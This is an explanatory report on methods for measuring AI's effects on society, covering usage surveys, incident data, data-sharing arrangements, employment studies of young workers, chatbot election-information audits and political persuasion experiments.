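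A longitudinal survey repeats the same questions, so it can show change. The Global Pulse, run by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, does this every two months. Jackson, in *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*, describes questions on three subjects:

- **Diffusion:** how often people notice AI systems, whether their employer expects them to use AI, whether they ask it for personal advice, and whether they know somebody who has lost a job to automation.
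- **Trust:** how far they trust chatbots, AI companies, doctors, faith leaders and elected representatives to act in their interest.
- **Impact:** whether each technology is worth its risks, and whether AI will make things like the cost of living and free time better or worse over the next decade.

In the first results, chatbots ranked second in trust, behind family doctors and ahead of the companies that make them. Only 29% of respondents said no when asked whether they trusted AI more than their elected representatives. The other 71% may include people who weren't sure, so that figure can't be taken as the share who trust AI more. No technology had strong support from more than 25% of respondents, and fewer than 15% expected their daily lives to change profoundly.

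Jackson says that the indicators cover a wide range of societies but does not list the countries or the number of respondents, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. Sample size also determines how soon a trend can be detected. With 1,000 new respondents in each round, the 29% would have to change by about four percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even with a large sample, the share of people who know somebody who lost a job is not a rate of job loss, because dozens of respondents may know the same person.

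Public opinion can change fast enough to make frequent polling worthwhile. MINT Research describes US polls in which Heatmap Pro asked an identically worded question about local data centres four times. Opposition rose from 42% to 75% in a year.

### Incident reports, official statistics and field studies

Incident reports describe particular cases of harm, including rare ones that disappear in averages. Civil society groups run several databases, such as the AI Incident Database, and fill them mostly from public sources. The reports can show how something went wrong but not how often it does, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. If reports double, the cause may be more harm, more use or more press attention. Dividing incidents by the number of uses would help separate these explanations, but that number is in providers' logs. Some cases also come to light only months later.

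Stein and colleagues want governments to collect incident reports that include evidence of how AI contributed. They suggest starting cheaply, by having officials gather public reports, before moving to an ombudsman or compulsory reporting of major incidents. They also warn that others can use published details to learn how to cause harm.

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI, whichever company supplies it, and includes firms that use none. National statistics on employment, wages or exam results cover the outcomes people care about most. But a business that reports using AI might have one employee using a chatbot or a fully automated call centre, and a change in a national figure has many possible causes.

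Field studies look closely at AI use in a real workplace, school or clinic. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The same employees produced more as they adopted new tools. But reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week, so human attention had become the bottleneck, which national statistics would not have revealed.

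This detail comes from one unusual firm, which builds and sells the tools. Following the same employees over time controls for fixed differences between them, but the models improved during the study and the work may have changed too. A firm could separate the effect of new tools from these other changes by giving the tools to randomly chosen teams first.

### The gaps that NIST found

NIST, the US standards agency, published AI 800-4, a report on the difficulties of monitoring, in March 2026. According to NIST's *New Report*, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the literature. Staff sorted quotations from both by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring:

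| Category | A question about the AI tutor |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still give correct hints after an update? |
| Operational | Does it stay online during lessons? |
| Human factors | Do pupils understand its hints and know they are talking to AI? |
| Security | Can pupils trick it into giving answers? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the law on children's data? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help pupils to flourish? |

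NIST defines the last category as measuring "system properties that have wide downstream impacts". Such a property, for example an AI tutor's tendency to give away answers, is not itself an impact, and neither is an ImpactBench score.

NIST lists several gaps, including a lack of metrics for benefits to people and too little research on how people and AI systems change each other's behaviour over time. The first gap biases decisions because if a school counts an AI tutor's harmful answers but doesn't measure learning, it can find evidence of harm but not of benefit. Other gaps affect every category, including a shortage of trusted guidelines and poor information sharing, particularly about incidents. Practical barriers include scattered logs and the difficulty of scaling up human review when companies release products quickly.

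The report collects experts' views and does not test any monitoring method. It leaves basic questions open, such as how often to monitor and how to combine automated checks with human ones. Rao and colleagues note that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods.

### Who holds the data, and what outsiders need

Pratt and Tanjaya's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* describes how evidence of a model's impacts is split among different groups. The company that develops a model may not see how other firms' products use it. Those firms have the usage data, but privacy duties and competition discourage them from sharing it. Users know what happened to them afterwards. Researchers and officials who want to combine all this evidence often have access to none of it. Pratt and Tanjaya found that model providers generally don't share even aggregated information on impacts, although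 Anthropic's usage reports are an early exception. Evidence is harder still to collect for models that anyone can download, because people can run them on their own computers, where no company keeps a central log.

CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) discusses three ways for outsiders to get usage data: donations from users, transparency reports from companies, and direct sharing with researchers.

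Researchers can also study real conversations that users donate or sell. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 ChatGPT users downloaded their histories, donated them and answered a survey. Their conversations averaged six turns, more than twice as many as in the comparison datasets. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that a data company had paid volunteers to share. Researchers can ask donors what happened after a conversation, which logs don't record, but people who donate or sell their conversations may not be typical users.

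AI companies have barely begun to share usage data directly with outside researchers. In spring 2026, Anthropic let METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. The contracts allowed the groups to publish results inconvenient to Anthropic, which could review their work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and content that could help with misuse.

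The outside groups saw only categories and percentages. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody could read the text to check, so the groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions worked there but gave misleading results on Claude's logs, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic also altered or removed some categories that described ways around its safeguards, affecting less than 5% in each study. It found the programme slow and expensive to run, and has not decided how far to expand it.

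Governments could require AI companies to share more data. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to seek no more from companies than a customer could get, but Stein and colleagues would have them request data on usage by industry, region and purpose. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies and has the legal power to demand data from businesses. Voluntary sharing is more flexible, but it skews the data towards the most cooperative companies. The EU's AI Act already requires some monitoring after release and the documentation of serious incidents.

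Compulsory access also has risks. Figures broken down by industry could reveal a company's plans to its competitors. Stein and Dunlop (2024) warn in *Safe beyond sale* that governments scanning people's chats would limit political freedom. Aggregated figures avoid most of that danger and would be enough to show, for example, that many hospitals depend on the same model.

Outsiders cannot estimate an effect on people from aggregated figures alone. They also need shared definitions across several companies, conversations they have permission to read to check the classifier, and a way to link use to outcomes. A school authority is well placed to arrange that link because it is a customer. It could require the tutor company to supply each pupil's usage under a code. The authority could then match the codes to marks itself and give researchers only the matched data, without names. If it also switched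 off the tutor in a random half of its classes, researchers could use the same records to measure the tutor's effect on pupils and see how they used it.

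## Measuring effects on employment

Researchers can't withhold AI from a random half of a country's employers, so most studies of employment compare occupations that AI could change a great deal with occupations it could hardly change. Their results depend heavily on how researchers sort the occupations, and on whether employment in the two groups would have changed similarly without AI.

### From feasible tasks to observed use

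Many of these studies sort occupations using ratings from 2023. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues rated whether a language model could at least double the speed of each task listed in O*NET. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks, so one with four tasks at 1, four at 0.5 and two at 0 would score 0.6.

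That score doesn't mean that 60% of the jobs will disappear, because an exposure score contains no information about demand or about whether anyone has adopted the technology. Suppose AI doubles the speed of a translation agency's staff on tasks that fill half of their day, so that each translation takes three-quarters as long as before. If cheaper translation brings in a third more orders, the agency needs as many translators as it had. It needs fewer if orders grow by less than that, and has to hire if they grow by more.

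Earlier forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, describe a prominent measure that classified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had continued to grow at a healthy rate.

The 2023 ratings also reflect the language models of that time. Wan and colleagues re-estimate exposure by using a language model to simulate a worker who uses a chatbot for a task. The simulation lists the steps of the task, how long each takes and how much time the chatbot saves. By this measure, models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of US occupations. But Claude's published usage data showed little use for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings. Apart from chatbots' own limits, such as their inability to do physical work, the main obstacles were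 privacy rules and companies' proprietary systems. Simulated workers may also get more out of a chatbot than real ones would, as GPT-4o's simulated patients did in the Oxford study.

Massenkoff and McCrory, who are economists at Anthropic, bring actual use into the measure. Their "observed exposure" combines the 2023 ratings with the company's usage logs:

1. Keep only the tasks that the 2023 ratings class as feasible, with or without extra software.
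2. Count a task as covered if Claude's logs show enough work-related use of it.
3. Give full weight to use that automates the task and half weight to use in which a person works with Claude.
4. Average the results over the occupation, weighting each task by the share of working time it takes.

A hypothetical office clerk spends 40% of the day on routine questions that Claude could answer, and use for this task in the logs is mostly automated. Another 30% goes to writing letters, which people usually draft together with Claude. Updating company records takes 20% and is feasible for Claude but rare in the logs. The last 10% is greeting visitors. Counting the letters at half weight, the clerk's observed exposure is 40% plus 15%, or 55%, although Claude could feasibly do tasks that fill 90% of the day.

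Anthropic reports that about 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations were feasible, while observed use covered about 33%. Part of the gap comes from the weighting, under which a programmer who used Claude for every task but never handed over a whole one would score no more than 50%. The logs also omit ChatGPT and all other competitors, so the 33% is not the share of programming work that involves AI. It could rise next year because Claude won customers from its rivals.

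Coverage varies widely by occupation. Computer programmers have the highest, at 75%, and data entry clerks reach 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, have none, because their tasks appear too rarely in the logs. For every ten additional points of coverage, the employment growth projected by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. There is no such relationship with the 2023 ratings alone. This result mildly supports observed exposure as a measure, but both it and the Bureau's figures are predictions.

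### What adoption surveys add

Measuring how many employers use AI requires business surveys, such as the US Census Bureau's, because one company's logs can't provide that figure. In France, Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026. Of the firms using it, 31% had already seen productivity gains, or about one in five of all firms surveyed. The most common obstacle to using it more was a lack of use cases, named by 38% of firms.

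The French survey covered some 7,000 firms but excluded wholesale and retail trade and all firms with fewer than 20 employees. Comparing its 67% with a figure for all American businesses would therefore exaggerate any difference between the countries. Weighting also affects the results, because a survey that counts every business equally mostly describes very small firms, while one that weights them by their number of employees mostly describes large ones.

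Adoption figures help most in interpreting a finding that employment in exposed occupations has not changed. If few firms use AI, it is too early to judge, but if most have used it intensively for years, the finding is real evidence that AI and jobs can coexist. Surveys can also record expectations. According to Genre and Parpais, French firms expect larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment, though they may revise these plans.

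### What the employment data show

Three studies from 2026 look at young workers in particular: Massenkoff and McCrory's paper from March; *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, from August; and *Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, which the Banque de France published in October. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the French figures.

| Study | Data | Comparison | Result |
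|---|---|---|---|
| Massenkoff and McCrory | US household survey | The quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure, and the 30% with none | No clear difference in unemployment, but 14% fewer job starts in exposed occupations at ages 22 to 25 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, to June 2026 | The two most exposed fifths of occupations and the other three | Employment at ages 22 to 25 is 19% lower than if it had kept pace |
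| Bergeaud and colleagues | French administrative records of hires and contract endings, to March 2026 | The most and least exposed occupations | Permanent hires at ages 21 to 29 fell by 28% and 7.5% respectively |

The 19% comes from two changes since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a shortfall of 19%. Employers hired fewer of these young people, while separations (people leaving or losing jobs) fell, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs. Total employment in the age group dropped by only about 2%, and across all ages it rose by about 6% in the sample.

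The gap has widened, though by less than the paper's successive headline figures suggest. The earlier figures, 13% and then 16%, were regression estimates that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. On the current measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

Two further patterns make AI a plausible cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers, though most general shocks to an occupation would have affected them too. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. An occupation one standard deviation higher on automated use had about 10% weaker employment growth among its youngest workers. Use that complements people's work was not associated with weaker growth.

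Unemployment has moved much less. Anthropic's analysis found a slight increase for exposed workers relative to unexposed ones, but it was indistinguishable from zero. The analysis could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a doubling of the exposed group's unemployment rate from 3% to 6%. But exposed workers are a quarter of American workers, and one percentage point of unemployment in that group is roughly 400,000 people, so an effect too small to detect could still be serious for those involved.

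The same paper found that the share of young people starting a job in an exposed occupation each month had fallen by about half a percentage point, while the rate for unexposed occupations stayed at 2%. The average decline since ChatGPT's release was 14%, which is only just statistically significant. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected the chart on 8 March because it had reversed the labels of the two groups, so earlier copies may contain the error.

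In France, contract endings also fell at ages 21 to 29, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Much of the fall in hiring therefore reflects fewer vacancies left by departing staff. Suppose each group of occupations had started with 100 hires and 100 endings a year. The most exposed group would now have 72 hires and 77 endings, a net loss of 5 jobs, while the least exposed would have a net loss of 1.5. The groups would differ by more than 20 hires but by only 3.5 net jobs. This fits Bergeaud and colleagues' finding of no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. The study also estimates that young people now get about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the most exposed occupations, but these are not 75,000 lost jobs.

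Statistics Canada was more sceptical, finding little evidence that AI caused the fall in hiring of young people, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. In *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA*, the Banque du Canada also sees little sign of a large effect, but some indications that certain people find it harder to get work in the most exposed occupations.

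### Why the studies can differ

Some of these results are compatible because the studies measure different things. If graduates can't find jobs in exposed occupations and instead stay at university or work in cafés, employment in those occupations falls without unemployment rising. Countries also differ in employment law and in how quickly firms adopt AI. In addition, a study of permanent contracts misses people who get temporary ones.

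Even within one country, results can depend on which employers the data cover. The US payroll records come from clients of ADP, a payroll company, and over-represent large firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared them with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. In the payroll data for 2022 to 2024, young people's employment growth was about 13 points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the national survey, it was about 2 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher.

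The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services, where both showed a gap of more than 20 points. They disagreed most on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the disagreement, and young people may also have found exposed jobs at small firms outside the payroll sample. The direction of the 19% result is therefore more certain than its size, and a ministry should not multiply it by the number of young workers in the country.

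### Separating AI from earlier trends

Studies like these rely on difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. In an invented example, both groups start with employment at 100:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 100 | 88 | −12 |
| Comparison jobs | 100 | 98 | −2 |

The estimated effect is −12 − (−2), or a loss of 10 points. This assumes that without AI, exposed jobs would have lost 2 points, as comparison jobs did. But suppose exposed jobs had already been losing 6 points over each earlier period of the same length, while comparison jobs were stable. If that decline had continued without AI, exposed jobs would have fallen to 100 − 2 − 6 = 92. They are at 88, so the estimated loss from AI shrinks to 4 points.

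Estimates of AI's effect on employment can depend heavily on whether an earlier trend would have continued, which is a matter of judgement. In US payroll data, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, when the pandemic favoured office work. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and relative employment has since fallen roughly another 18 points. If the decline from 2020 to 2022 had continued at the same pace, it would have produced a further fall of about 19 points by June 2026, enough to account for the whole drop without any effect from AI. If that decline was only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped once the boom was over, and something else must explain all 18 points.

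Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour the second reading, since a return to normal would not leave employment so far below its old level. Theirs is the more natural reading, but this argument rules out only one alternative. Some other lasting change could have begun during the pandemic, and the paper presents its results as descriptive facts rather than estimates of AI's causal effect.

The estimate can also be wrong if AI changes employment in the comparison jobs. Suppose the two groups in the invented example are equally large, with no earlier trend, and for every 100 exposed jobs, AI leads three people who would have held one to take a comparison job instead. Without them, comparison employment would be 95, so AI has reduced exposed employment by 7 points and raised comparison employment by 3, a net loss of 4 jobs among the original 200. The simple calculation still gives a 10-point loss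 because it counts each move twice, as a job lost in one group and a job gained in the other.

### Interest rates, remote work and hiring corrections

Fortune (2026) reports that critics raised other explanations soon after the first payroll results appeared in August 2025. One is the rise in US interest rates, which began in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make firms postpone expansion, and firms can easily put off hiring beginners. Yet the occupations most exposed to AI are generally less sensitive to interest rates than jobs such as construction. Adjusting for that sensitivity left the payroll estimate for the most exposed fifth of occupations at 18 points. The employment gap also kept growing long after rates had peaked. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in goods-producing industries,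 and office work may have responded differently in 2022.

Remote work is harder to separate from AI, because a language model can often help with jobs that people can do from home. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) makes this link for the French figures. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports research suggesting that working from home weakens firms' incentive to hire young people. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so remote beginners are less attractive hires.

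In the payroll data, adjusting for remote work narrows the 18-point gap to 15 points. A gap also appears among occupations that people can't easily do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. But Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much more of the pattern. The two causes may also reinforce each other, since firms that had adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

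A third possibility is that technology companies were correcting for heavy hiring during the pandemic. They cut back in 2022 and 2023, so their beginners might have struggled even without AI. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the payroll estimate, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. A general slowdown in hiring could still hurt beginners everywhere, because they need to find jobs while older workers can keep the ones they have.

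Adjusting for education matters most. When researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the 18-point gap falls to 9. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, with a 95% confidence interval from a shortfall of 19 points to an advantage of 3. Something other than AI may have affected graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the written knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data aren't yet sufficient to tell which explanation is right, so anyone who quotes the 18-point gap should also quote the 8-point one.

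### Which indicators move first

A firm that needs fewer people can usually stop recruiting before it dismisses anyone. Vacancies should therefore change first, followed by hiring, total employment and unemployment. For example, suppose a firm with 100 employees normally loses and replaces 15 a year. If it cuts hiring by 40%, it recruits nine people and has 94 employees after a year. Its hiring has fallen by 40%, but its employment has fallen by only 6%.

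Vacancies are an early but unreliable indicator. AI makes job advertisements easy to write, and employers may post more of them with less intention of hiring. Advertisements for one role can also fall while those for a related role rise. Hires of beginners are a better early indicator if they are reported alongside separations. Without separations, the French figures would look like a collapse in employment. Hiring also reacts quickly to the business cycle, so it produces more false alarms than slower measures.

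Unemployment figures reflect effects later and miss some of the people affected. The US survey classifies unemployed people by their previous job, so it can't assign an occupation to someone who has never had a job. But unemployment figures count people who want work and can't find it, which is closer to the harm governments worry about.

Pay also tends to lag, because employers seldom cut salaries and often review them only once a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, but their data exclude bonuses, overtime and shares. Average pay can even rise when firms employ fewer beginners. If a firm employs ten juniors on $30,000 and ten seniors on $60,000, the average salary is $45,000. With only five juniors, it is $50,000, although nobody has had a raise. Following the same employees over time avoids this error, as does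 comparing starting salaries for the same role.

### Could larger effects still be hidden?

These indicators could miss a transformation of employment because they measure the wrong things or measure too early. Firms may need years to reorganise around a new technology. An accounts department might also use AI to process invoices and move its staff to customer service, which would change their work completely but not the number of employees. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes the net effect on total employment as uncertain, since AI can both replace labour and raise demand for it.

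Current employment totals can't rule out large effects from AI in the future. But a prediction that such effects will eventually appear can't be tested unless forecasters specify which indicator should change, by how much and by when. For example, someone might predict that firms with two years of intensive AI use will hire a third fewer beginners than similar firms without it. If adoption spreads and that gap doesn't appear, the forecast was wrong.

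If employers were moving workers out of exposed work within their firms on a large scale, payroll records should also show more switching between occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between levels of exposure. This is only partial evidence, because about 30% of job titles were missing and the researchers filled in many of them from the same worker's other records, which would hide some moves. Job titles can also stay the same while the tasks behind them change. Surveying the same employees each year about how they divide their time would reveal such changes, and linking their answers to payroll records would show whether the people whose tasks changed kept their jobs and pay.

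Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can miss jobs that AI eliminates at the non-users. If adopters become more efficient and win customers from their rivals, their workforce may hold steady while the rivals' shrinks, and AI will look harmless to employment or even good for it. To catch this, researchers need to add up jobs across the whole local industry, including firms that closed. The US payroll study goes a small way toward this by grouping states by how much their workers use Claude. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states with the heaviest use, although those states may differ in other ways too.

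## Measuring effects on elections

Payroll records show what happened to individual workers, but ballots are secret, so researchers can't look up how somebody voted after talking to a chatbot. Most studies of AI and elections therefore measure something that comes before the vote. Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- the accuracy of the answers that AI products give voters
- the power of conversations with AI to change political opinions
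- the amount of synthetic (AI-made) content and the number of people it reaches
- changes in turnout, votes and trust

Only the last is an effect on an election. A chatbot can give many wrong answers that few voters see, and a fake video can reach millions of people who had already made up their minds.

### One false claim at three layers

Weidinger and colleagues use the example of misinformation to show how their three layers apply to a single concern. A chatbot might, for instance, tell people that they must bring identification to the polling station in a place that doesn't require it.

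At the capability layer, evaluators would check the chatbot's answers against the official rules to measure how often it makes this claim. But accuracy doesn't fully predict whether content will mislead people. Many people can be deceived by a real photograph with a false caption, though nobody is fooled by a video of a cat scuba diving. Weidinger and colleagues therefore suggest also rating how believable an output is and how much it matters at the time. A fake video of police brutality, for example, could do more damage just before an election.

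At the human interaction layer, an experiment could test whether people believe the claim and change their plans. It should also test whether they disbelieve true claims. Labeling AI-made items may lead people to trust unlabeled items more, including false ones.

At the systemic layer, researchers would estimate how many voters saw the claim and whether turnout or trust changed. Evaluators can anticipate these effects before deployment but can't measure them, because they appear only after enough people have used the system for long enough.

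| Quantity | Layer | Measurement for the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Capability | Share of answers that tell voters to bring identification |
| Persuasion | Human interaction | Share of readers who believe it, compared with readers of a correct answer |
| Amount and reach | Systemic impact | Number of voters who saw it |
| Turnout, votes and trust | Systemic impact | Turnout of voters without identification, compared with similar voters who never saw it |

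### What chatbots told voters

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's search summaries. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on 151,872 answers covering 63 close races. The questions were popular Google autocomplete suggestions, used word for word. They are realistic searches, but people may phrase questions differently to a chatbot and ask follow-up questions.

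In an October sample of answers about voting logistics, 13.9% contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step. The smaller figure is the better indicator of harm because an outdated detail often doesn't affect whether somebody can vote.

Error rates varied widely by product. By Gardner's figures, about a third of Claude's answers on voting contained a wrong or outdated fact, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. The overall 14% is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate voters encountered. To estimate that rate, an auditor would have to weight each product by how many people ask it about voting, which would give ChatGPT far more weight than Claude.

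According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's objection is fair in principle, because voters use the app, and a company can add instructions, web search and links to official sources that the developer interface lacks. But if the app and the developer interface gave comparable results, those additions did little to improve the answers to these questions. Publishing both sets of answers to the same questions, collected on the same days, would show how much the additions helped.

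Web search can greatly change what chatbots tell voters about an election. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) reports that chatbots picked up breaking news within hours when they searched the web. When they relied on training data, some discussed a candidate's 2020 presidential run but not his current run for governor. The same model could pass or fail an audit depending on whether search is on, so auditors have to test the product that voters use as well as the model behind it. They should also record the date, the model version and whether the product searched.

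Studies should report refusal rates alongside error rates, because a chatbot that declines every question makes no errors. In Gardner's figures, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Audits report very different error rates partly because they count different things. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated, a looser standard than being wrong. The newsletter Anchor Change reports that Demos, a British think tank, got misinformation in response to 34% of its questions about three Scottish constituencies, including invented scandals and false claims that voters needed identification. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) covers a review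 of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found basic errors at rates of up to 48%. A guide contains many facts, so it has more chances to be wrong than a single answer does. If each fact independently had a 6% chance of error, about 46% of guides with ten facts would contain at least one mistake.

An accurate answer can also leave out what a voter needs. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google AI were becoming more accurate but still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers, and that they directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Fortune (2024) reported that when election officials and researchers tested five language models in early 2024, the chatbots were prone to sending voters to polling places that didn't exist. These audits used different questions, so comparing them can't show how far error rates have fallen. Researchers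 could track error rates by asking the same questions before each election.

### How many voters ask

AP-NORC, a US polling centre, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Smaller shares had used or planned to use it to find out how to vote (12%), find out how to register (10%) or decide whom to vote for (10%). These figures include people who planned to use AI, some of whom probably never did.

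If each of the 12% asked one question about how to vote, and the answers were as reliable as those in the audit, about 0.7% of adults, or nearly two million people, received an answer that could mislead them. The number who lost their vote would be much smaller, since many would have already known the rule, checked it elsewhere or not voted anyway.

Other surveys give different figures because their questions differ. In March, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 56% of adults never use chatbots for information about politics, so up to 44% sometimes do. About 24% said they use chatbots to check something they had seen or heard, which a question about candidates would miss. Surveys also miss people who don't realise they are reading AI output, such as a summary above their search results. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) says only that few American voters "knowingly"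 turn to chatbots for information about politics and elections.

The same behaviour can look much rarer in company logs, because they count conversations rather than people. People asked Claude for voting advice in 0.01% of its US conversations. If the average user had a hundred conversations over the period, that could mean one user in a hundred asked once.

### How far conversations change opinions

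The largest persuasion experiments measure how much people's opinions change after they talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) describes conversations between 76,977 UK adults, recruited online, and 19 language models. Each person talked to one model, which had instructions to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference in final ratings between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

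The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than one point, although fears about AI in politics often focus on personalised messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear gain from tailoring messages, but they found no clear gain from interaction either. The two papers' results therefore differ on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive.

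Hackenburg and colleagues tried different styles of argument, and telling the model to use facts and evidence helped most, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. It also made some models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Another AI model checked the claims in all the experiments, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

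The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Accuracy more likely fell because a model trying to produce as many relevant facts as possible runs out of true ones. An audit using neutral questions would miss this fall in accuracy, so evaluators should measure persuasion and accuracy in the same conversations.

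*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) studied candidate preferences, which are closer to votes than policy opinions are. It randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the top two candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of the paper.

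Here too, persuasion and inaccuracy went together, but Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots' facts were less reliable when they supported right-wing positions. This happened even though the models had been instructed to be truthful, they note in the commentary, as quoted by Nature Asia (2025). Testing a chatbot only when it argues for one party could therefore give the wrong error rate for the other.

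These results don't show whether AI persuades better than a skilled person would. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. Compared with that group, ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points more, elite debaters by 8.3, and AI by about 13. The debaters had paid time to prepare and cash bonuses for success. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they moved opinions by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

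The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. This fits the earlier finding that the quantity of information matters. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This is evidence that AI can affect behaviour as well as opinions, though it is probably easier to persuade people to give to a well-known charity than to abandon their party.

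### From an experiment to an election result

Suppose a campaign's chatbot improves a candidate's lead by 4 points among the people who talk to it. It reaches 10% of those who vote, and half of the shift lasts until polling day. This is a simple case of the general formula for aggregate effects:

4 points × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.2 points

With a million voters, the lead would change by 2,000 votes. That could decide a very close race but not most others.

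The share of voters reached is probably the hardest of the three numbers to estimate from an experiment, because participants were paid to take part, whereas a voter at home can ignore the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as a critical bottleneck, because the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may also be the hardest to get people to have. If the campaign reached only 1% of voters, the overall effect would be 0.02 points. If it concentrated on one district and reached half of the voters there, the effect in that district would be one point. AP-NORC's 10% who used or planned to use AI to decide their vote can't simply be substituted for the 10% here, since most of them would have asked a general chatbot that had no instructions to favour a candidate.

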